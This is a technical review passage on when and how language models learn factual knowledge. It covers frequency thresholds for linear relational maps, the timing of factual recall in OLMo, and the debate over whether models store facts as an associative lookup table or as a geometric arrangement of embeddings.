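The input embeddings seem to develop later than the unembedding, probably because the two were measured differently. A probe needs only one direction that separates animals from other words, while a correlation of distances depends on the relative positions of all the words. Papadimitriou and Prince applied their own measure to the unembedding and found that the unembedding developed at about the same time as the embeddings.

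Much of the early change falls near step 1,430, where Pythia's warm-up ends. Some of this timing could therefore reflect the learning-rate schedule rather than anything about language. The run with a shorter warm-up is too coarse to settle this.

### Linear relations and how often facts appear

The timetable covers words and grammar, which appear in almost every sentence. Facts such as the capital of Peru appear far less often, so when a model learns them may depend more on how many times they have appeared in its training data. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this for linear relational embeddings, the maps that Hernandez and colleagues fitted to relations in GPT-J.

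They used about two dozen factual relations and eight checkpoints of each OLMo model, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For each checkpoint, they counted how often each fact's subject and object had occurred in the same training sequence, fitted a map for each relation, and measured how often edits based on that map succeeded. They preferred this measure to faithfulness because an early model may give the same answer to almost every question, and a map can match that answer without representing the relation.

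The success of the edits had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times that subjects and objects had co-occurred. The correlations with how often the subjects or the objects appeared on their own were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. Above a certain average count, edits succeeded more than 90% of the time:

| Model | Average co-occurrences per fact |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | About 2,000 |
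| OLMo-1B | About 4,000 |

In the OLMo models, this threshold was the same early and late in training. If the average country and its capital co-occur once in every 100 million tokens, OLMo-7B would reach 1,000 co-occurrences after 100 billion tokens, and its linear map from countries to capitals should then work well. A relation whose facts are ten times rarer would need a trillion tokens. Relations would therefore become linear at different times, depending more on how often their facts appear in the text than on the stage of training. The smaller OLMo model seems to need more examples, but three models are too few to establish an effect of model size.

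Some relations have linear representations even though their pairs co-occur less often than the threshold, so frequent co-occurrence may be sufficient but not necessary. A model can also answer correctly about facts it does not represent linearly. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits succeeded for only 44% of the stars. Each star and its constellation had co-occurred only about 21 times on average. For other relations, the linear map formed before the model could answer reliably. At one checkpoint, edits to the country a food comes from worked 65% of the time, while the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly.

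The link is strong enough that Merullo and colleagues could train a statistical model to estimate from OLMo's maps how often an object had appeared in the training text. They then applied it, without further training, to GPT-J, which had learned from different text. For relations absent from the statistical model's training data, 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when it used only the probabilities and accuracy of the language model's answers. Some estimates were far off. Its estimate for Boötes, the constellation of the star Arcturus, was 346 times the true count.

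This evidence is correlational. Relations with frequent facts, such as those about countries, may also have fewer possible answers or more regular wording, and either could make a linear map more accurate. Frequency could also act indirectly. Rohweder and colleagues found that a relation tends to be linear when its answers are prominent in the subjects' vectors, and training on text where "Peru" appears near "Lima" thousands of times might well produce that prominence. To test the threshold directly, researchers would have to train models on text in which the same facts appear at different rates.

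### When a model learns facts

Models also reach high accuracy on different kinds of fact at different times. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B on 160 facts at 40 checkpoints and in the finished model. The model first answered 80% of the questions about places and similar categories correctly after 104 billion tokens, but took 293 billion to reach 80% on the names of authors, directors and CEOs. The correct name was usually among its ten most probable answers slightly earlier, so part of the delay came from choosing between candidates. The researchers suggest that names are harder because the training text contains many more well-known people than well-known places.

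They also traced which attention heads and MLP layers contributed to each answer. They called a head general if it contributed across the whole sentence for many facts, and more specialised if it contributed only to answers for one relation or to a single answer. Between the first checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, and the end of training, the number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads rose from 94 to 233, heads specific to one relation's answers from 8 to 78, and heads specific to a single answer from 11 to 99.

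General attention heads mostly kept their role, while heads for single answers changed often. Only about a fifth of the single-answer heads were the same in the finished model and the checkpoint before it, but that checkpoint was at 838 billion of some 2,700 billion tokens, with more than two-thirds of training still to come. A head could also gain or lose a role by crossing a fixed threshold, and the single-answer roles were based on very little data. MLP layers were more stable than heads. This is compatible with MLP layers storing facts, but individual neurons could change their function without changing the layer's role.

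Hakimi and colleagues observed a single training run, so they can't say whether the new heads made the model more accurate. Zucchet and colleagues came closer to a causal explanation in 2025 by training language models on a synthetic factual recall task. The models' performance plateaued before they learned individual facts, and the attention circuits needed for recall formed during this plateau. The plateau was shorter when some facts appeared much more often than others. Because the researchers controlled the training data, they could show that the distribution of facts can affect when a model begins to learn them, at least in a simplified task.

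## Lookup table or geometric map, from 2025

Checkpoints can show when a model starts to recall a fact, but not how the model stores it. Theorists have proposed two possibilities. In an associative memory, a weight matrix stores facts as pairs, and the embeddings are arbitrary labels for looking them up. In a geometric memory, the arrangement of the embeddings stores the facts. Both can give the same answers to every question in the training data, but a geometric memory also represents relationships between items that were never paired in training, as a map shows the distance between towns that aren't neighbours.

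### The case for a lookup table

In 2023 Bietti and colleagues proposed that transformer weights work as an associative memory. In its simplest form, the weight matrix is

W = Σ φ(v)φ(u)ᵀ

where φ(u) and φ(v) are embeddings and the sum runs over all stored pairs, such as u = "France" and v = "Paris". Each term is an outer product, a matrix whose entries are the products of one number from each vector.

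To look up France, the network multiplies W by φ(France). Each stored pair then contributes φ(v) times the dot product of φ(u) and φ(France). If all embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, this dot product is 1 when u is France and 0 for every other subject, so the result is exactly φ(Paris).

A space of m dimensions has room for only m vectors at exact right angles, but random vectors are nearly at right angles, with dot products typically around 1/√m. Each of n stored pairs therefore adds an error of about 1/m to the score of a wrong answer, and because these errors are random, they add up to only about √n/m. With 384 dimensions and 1,500 facts, the total error is about 0.1, while the right answer scores 1. The error becomes as large as the correct score only when n reaches m², which is the number of entries in W.

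Nichani, Lee and Bietti proved in 2025 that in a one-layer transformer with random, fixed embeddings, the number of facts the weights can store grows in proportion to the number of parameters, apart from logarithmic factors. Either the attention or the MLP parameters can store them. No method could do much better with arbitrary facts, because each one adds information that the parameters have to hold.

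Training can easily produce such a lookup table. Gradient descent changes a weight matrix by adding outer products, and Nichani et al. observed that a single step can build the whole table if the embeddings are wide enough and the loss is simplified. The lookup-table account also fits the view of MLP layers as key-value memories. It doesn't require the facts to follow a pattern, so it suits facts such as the capitals of countries.

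### Ten lookups at once

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues accept this account for facts that are unrelated to one another. Their paper, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2026, first released in 2025), tests facts that link into chains.

The researchers used a path-star graph, which has a root with thousands of arms of equal length. Each arm is a chain of nodes. Every node is a token, and every link between neighbours is a fact. The model learns the links one at a time, in both directions. It is also trained on a second task, in which it is given the last node of an arm, called the leaf, and has to output the path from the root to that leaf. They trained it on the paths for 75% of the arms and tested it on the rest, for which it had been trained only on the separate links.

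The hard part is predicting the first node after the root. Each later node is the next one outward, but to choose the first, the model has to identify which of the thousands of arms ends in the given leaf. With a lookup table, it would have to trace the path from the leaf back to the root, one neighbour at a time, before it outputs anything.

A transformer can represent such a chain of lookups, but it should struggle to learn one. A network that gets four out of five lookups right still gives a wrong answer, so its loss is about the same as if it had got none right. The gradient therefore gives no indication of how to improve, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the task in 2024 to exploit this weakness. They described a new graph in each prompt, and their models never did better than chance at picking the first node, even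 on tiny graphs.

The models succeeded when the graph was stored in their weights instead of given in the prompt. Their accuracy on unseen arms was as high as 100% on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Random guessing among 10,000 arms would be right 0.01% of the time. The models still learned to predict the first node when the researchers removed the later, easier nodes from the loss, so they could not have worked backwards from those nodes. All the arms were the same length and shared only the root, so the models could not have learned shorter paths first or joined pieces of paths they already knew. Mamba, which has no attention, also succeeded.

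The researchers gave the models some help. On large graphs, the models needed the links in both directions, which avoids the reversal curse. They also received several "pause" tokens after the leaf, which gave them extra computation before answering.

The embeddings suggest how the models avoided the chain of lookups. The embedding of an arm's leaf was more similar to that of the first node on its own arm than to those of the first nodes on other arms. This was also true in a transformer trained only on separate links, which never saw a leaf and a first node together unless they were neighbours. If all the nodes of an arm have similar embeddings, the model can find the first node in one step by choosing the neighbour of the root whose embedding is most similar to the leaf's.

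The models also seem to rely on these embeddings, because models whose embeddings were frozen at random values failed the task even though their other weights could still be trained. It is less certain that chained lookups are unlearnable, because existing proofs mostly show that some function in a large class is hard to learn, without establishing that this particular one is.

### Explanations that don't fit

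A lookup table would satisfy the training objective just as well as a geometric map, so something else must favour the geometric solution. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider four possible explanations and argue against each.

The global arrangement also appeared in models trained only on separate links, without the path-finding task that could push a model towards it. After this training, practice on the first-node questions alone was enough for high accuracy on unseen arms.

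The geometry might also appear because the network is too small for a lookup table, or because regularisation rules one out. To test this on very small graphs, the researchers froze the embeddings and trained a single layer between them. Under these conditions, the same networks stored all the links as a lookup table. When the embeddings were trainable, the geometry appeared even in wide networks without weight decay or dropout.

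On the small graphs, wide networks formed a lookup table in two steps, while the geometry took about a hundred. This is evidence against the idea that gradient descent takes longer to find a lookup table.

The remaining possible explanation is that training gradually compresses the data, as it may in grokking. This works for modular addition, where a rule is much shorter than a table of sums. But a path-star graph has one link fewer than it has nodes, so a list of links is about as short as a list of positions. The researchers calculate that the lookup table needs at most twice the bits, or twice the weight norm, of the geometric solution, and in some settings no more.

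These arguments rule out simple versions of the explanations, but the researchers say a subtler measure of complexity, such as how flat the loss is around a solution, could still account for the preference. Several of the tests also used tiny graphs, and one of the networks had no attention and no nonlinear function.

### A path with four nodes

To find out where the geometry comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a simpler model based on Node2Vec, which embeds the nodes of a graph much as word2vec embeds words. Their version uses one embedding matrix for both input and output, with no layers in between. It has no separate matrix to hold a lookup table, so it can store links only in its embeddings.

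Such a model tends to arrange its embeddings along the strongest modes of a matrix that describes the graph. This matrix has a 1 for every pair of neighbours, and minus the number of neighbours on the diagonal. For a path of four nodes, 1–2–3–4, it is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The top mode has the eigenvalue 0 and the same value at every node, so it doesn't distinguish between nodes. The next mode, called the Fiedler vector, is (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65). Multiplying it by the first row gives −0.65 + 0.27 = −0.38, which is −0.59 times 0.65. The other rows give the same factor, so the eigenvalue is −0.59. The two remaining modes have eigenvalues of −2 and −3.41.

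If each node's embedding is its value in the Fiedler vector, the four nodes lie on a line in the right order. The table compares the distances between them with those in two other arrangements. One uses orthogonal vectors of length 1, as in an ideal lookup table. The other gives each node a vector with two adjacent 1s, such as (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) for node 1 and (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) for node 2.

| Pair | Links apart | Orthogonal vectors | Adjacent 1s | Fiedler vector |
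|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.38 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.54 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.31 |

Nodes 1 and 3 never appear together in training, and neither do nodes 1 and 4. Orthogonal vectors put every pair of nodes at the same distance, so their distances contain no information about the graph. With adjacent 1s, the distances distinguish neighbours from other pairs, but are the same for nodes two links apart and nodes three links apart. Only the Fiedler vector distinguishes those as well. Its distances are not exact, since nodes 2 and 3 are further apart than nodes 1 and 2 even though both pairs are one link apart, but they are enough to tell which node is nearer.

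The researchers warn that a three-dimensional plot can make the second kind of arrangement look like the third, so they also compared the embeddings directly with one another and measured how much of each mode the embeddings contained.

Strong modes carry information about long routes. Multiplying the plain table of neighbours, with zeros on the diagonal, by itself counts the routes of two steps, and further multiplications count longer routes. Each multiplication also multiplies every mode by its eigenvalue again, so the stronger modes increasingly dominate. For the four-node path, the two positive eigenvalues are 1.62 and 0.62, a ratio of 2.6, which grows to 123 for routes of five steps. A model that keeps mainly the strong modes therefore keeps mainly the long-range structure.

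### Why the weak modes disappear

In theories of mode-by-mode learning, a model favours strong modes because it has too few dimensions for the rest or because training stops early. Other analyses add regularisation or train on longer routes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed all of these conditions. Their simple model had 100 dimensions for graphs with far fewer nodes, and training continued well after it had fitted every link. The weak modes still faded, and on a ring-shaped graph the model ended up using only two dimensions.

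They explain this with a process that stops itself. Each update to the embedding matrix V is a product CV, where the matrix C depends on the model's current errors. During training, V loses its weak modes, while C gradually stops acting on the strong ones. Eventually almost nothing remains in V for C to act on, so CV is close to zero and the embeddings stop changing. They support this explanation with measurements and a partial proof, but have not shown exactly what the model converges to or under what conditions.

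This analysis cannot explain why a transformer learns the geometric solution instead of a lookup table, because the simple model can learn only the geometric one. The transformers' embeddings resembled the simple model's but were less orderly. The researchers suspect that a transformer mixes the two kinds of storage, which makes its geometry worse than it could be.

The geometry can also be hard to recognise. The table of neighbours for the four-node path has another mode, (0.37, −0.60, 0.60, −0.37), with eigenvalue −1.62. This zigzag mode gives neighbours opposite signs and nodes two links apart the same sign. The simple model can't use modes with negative eigenvalues, but a model with separate input and output matrices can. In that model only the eigenvalue's absolute value matters, so the zigzag mode is as strong as any other. Neighbours can then have a negative cosine similarity, although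 the embeddings still store the graph. The zigzag usually disappears when the training data also links every node to itself.

### Attributes side by side in one vector

A path-star graph has only one kind of link, but facts about people or countries involve many relations. In May 2026, Ravfogel and colleagues studied how a one-layer transformer handles multiple relations. For each relation, they gave every subject one attribute drawn at random from a shared pool, so no fact could be inferred from the others.

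They first show that a small network can store such facts if the embeddings hold most of the information. Each attribute gets its own code, a list whose entries are each 1 or −1. A subject's embedding lists the codes of its attributes in order. If Miles Davis's instrument has the code (1, −1) and his birthplace the code (−1, −1), his embedding is (1, −1, −1, −1).

The MLP then has to select the right part. For each part of the embedding, it computes a penalty f, which is 0 for the relation in the prompt and at least 2 for any other. It replaces every entry v with

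max(0, v − f) − max(0, −v − f)

With f = 0, the result is v. With f = 2 or more, both terms are 0, because v is always 1 or −1. The MLP adds up the parts, so a question about Miles Davis's instrument gives (1, −1) + (0, 0), the code for the trumpet. The MLP contains nothing specific to Miles Davis or any other subject.

For N subjects and R relations, the proof needs 6R·log₂N + 1 dimensions, which is 1,153 for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. Doubling the number of subjects adds 96 dimensions. The network still has about as many parameters in total as an associative memory, because its embedding matrix has a row for every subject. The construction moves the facts from the MLP to the embedding matrix, where retrieving them only requires reading a row.

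### The same MLP with new facts

Gradient descent found solutions of this kind. In one-layer transformers with 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough when the embeddings could learn, but the network needed 512 when they were random and frozen. A second experiment used eight relations and varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768. With learned embeddings, the required dimension rose by about the same amount each time the number of subjects doubled. With frozen embeddings and an MLP of fixed width, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects.

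The frozen networks also reached perfect accuracy when they were large enough. A transformer can therefore learn these facts as a lookup table, but it learned a different solution when its embeddings were trainable.

Linear readouts confirmed the difference. In networks with learned embeddings and enough dimensions, one matrix per relation recovered the right attribute almost perfectly from the embeddings of new subjects. With frozen embeddings, these readouts did no better than chance. Ravfogel and colleagues then used the readouts to replace one attribute in a subject's vector. The network's answer for that relation usually changed to match, and its other answers about the subject mostly stayed the same.

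The most direct test of the MLP used new facts. The researchers took a trained network, randomly reassigned all the attributes to subjects, and changed only the subject embeddings. They calculated each new embedding without training, as the shortest vector from which the old readouts would recover the subject's new attributes. The MLP then produced correct answers to a substantial share of the new questions, whereas an MLP that had stored the original pairs should have performed at chance. In networks that had learned with frozen embeddings, the same procedure left accuracy near chance.

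This is strong evidence that the MLP had learned to select an attribute by relation, whatever the attribute was. The subjects and attributes were still the same tokens, so the test does not show that the MLP could handle attributes it had never seen.

Networks that were too small also made different mistakes depending on how they stored facts. A network with 48 learned dimensions answered 59% of the questions correctly, and 84% of its wrong answers were other attributes of the same subject. A network with frozen embeddings answered 55% correctly, but only 39% of its wrong answers were of this kind. By chance, the share would be 0.37%. Ravfogel and colleagues note that language models also confuse related facts, such as one capital with another, but they have not tested whether the cause is the same.

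### Combining two facts

To answer "What is the calling code of the birthplace of Frida Kahlo?", a model has to find the birthplace and then its calling code. Boshi Wang and colleagues (2024) and Ye and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on such two-hop questions. According to Noroozizadeh and colleagues, the models in both studies learned the separate facts well before they could combine them in new ways, as in grokking. They interpret this as a lookup table forming first and a geometry forming later. Neither group described its results in these terms, so the two studies are at most indirect evidence for that interpretation.

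Work in 2025 by Wang's group and by Yuekun Yao and colleagues indicates that learning to combine synthetic facts takes exponentially more data, a curriculum that builds up from easier questions, or very long training. Huang and colleagues found that two-hop reasoning emerged only if attention kept its query and key matrices separate. Merging them into one matrix allows the same computations but changes the course of gradient descent. Noroozizadeh and colleagues see this as another case where storing links as two factors helps a model infer new ones.

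Ravfogel and colleagues calculated what a model needs to answer such questions directly. Their first solution uses a lookup table in each layer, with an MLP width proportional to the number of subjects times the number of relations. In their second, each embedding holds the answer to every chain of questions about its subject. With 16 relations, that is 256 answers for two steps and 65,536 for four, so the embedding dimension grows exponentially with the number of steps. They also prove that when the facts are random, a transformer needs either a wide MLP or a large embedding dimension, although their bound is loose for embeddings of intermediate size.

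Writing out the intermediate answers, known as chain of thought, removes most of the need for extra capacity. Once the model has written the birthplace, that token enters the network with its own embedding, which holds its own attributes. Each step then involves only one relation, so a single layer is enough for any number of steps. The researchers tested this with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions. Models trained to write out the steps answered almost perfectly even with four steps and 16 relations, while accuracy fell sharply without the written steps.

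This bound applies to models that must answer every possible chain of relations from every subject, so it does not contradict the path-star result, where models covered up to ten links without writing anything down. A path-star graph has only one such question per leaf, and its answer is the same for every node on the arm, so one cluster per arm is enough. The success on path-star graphs depends on this regularity and is little evidence of how models handle questions that combine arbitrary relations.

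Results on two-hop questions in ordinary language have been mixed. Ravfogel and colleagues cite studies in which language models struggled with such questions. In these studies, some correct answers seemed to come from a direct link between question and answer, with no sign of the intermediate step.

### Looking for the geometry in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for attributes of people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages in five pretrained models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to predict the unembedding row of the answer's first token from the subject's hidden state, then tested it on other subjects.

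In the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's top token was correct for 65% of the questions about people and 40% of those about films. The researchers had compiled these facts with help from the language model Claude, so they repeated the test with facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that each model knew. In three models, the probes were right 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always choosing the most common answer.

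The attributes were much harder to read from the token embeddings than from later layers. For people, the average score rose from 0.44 at the input to 0.69 in the best layer, on a scale where 1 means the correct token always ranks first. In the one-layer networks, by contrast, the embeddings held everything. One likely reason is that most names consist of several tokens. No single embedding can hold the attributes of Miles Davis if "Miles" and "Davis" are separate tokens that also occur in other names.

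A small experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained a one-layer model on about 184,000 sentences that stated the same kinds of fact. Probes on its embeddings were right 71% of the time when each word was a token, and more than 97% of the time when each entity was a single token.

Rohweder and colleagues propose that pretrained models use both kinds of storage in sequence. In the early and middle layers, a lookup-like process adds attributes to the subject's hidden state. In later layers, the model uses the relation to select one of these attributes, much as the MLP does in the one-layer network. On this account, associative memory describes how the attributes get into the hidden state, and geometric memory the state that results.

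Early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL enrich the subject's representation, which fits the first half of this account. The edits to subject vectors in GPT-J fit the second half, but they did not show which component makes the selection.

The first half is harder to establish, because a hidden state could come to contain many attributes in more than one way. The early layers might look up each subject separately, using nearly perpendicular vectors. They might also derive some attributes from the similarity of related subjects, since pretrained embeddings already group countries, months and animals. Linear probes succeed in both cases. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is unclear, even in principle, how to separate the two forms of storage in a network with many layers.

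The clearest causal evidence for geometric storage still comes from networks trained on artificial facts. The path-star transformers had 12 layers and were not pretrained on ordinary text, and Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed the selector by intervention only in one-layer networks. For a comparable test in a large model, researchers could put an invented person's attributes into a subject's hidden state, without changing any weights, and then ask the model about each attribute. Correct answers would show that the later layers can select from facts the model never stored. To test the lookup stage, researchers would also need to check whether the early layers treat similar subjects as unrelated keys.
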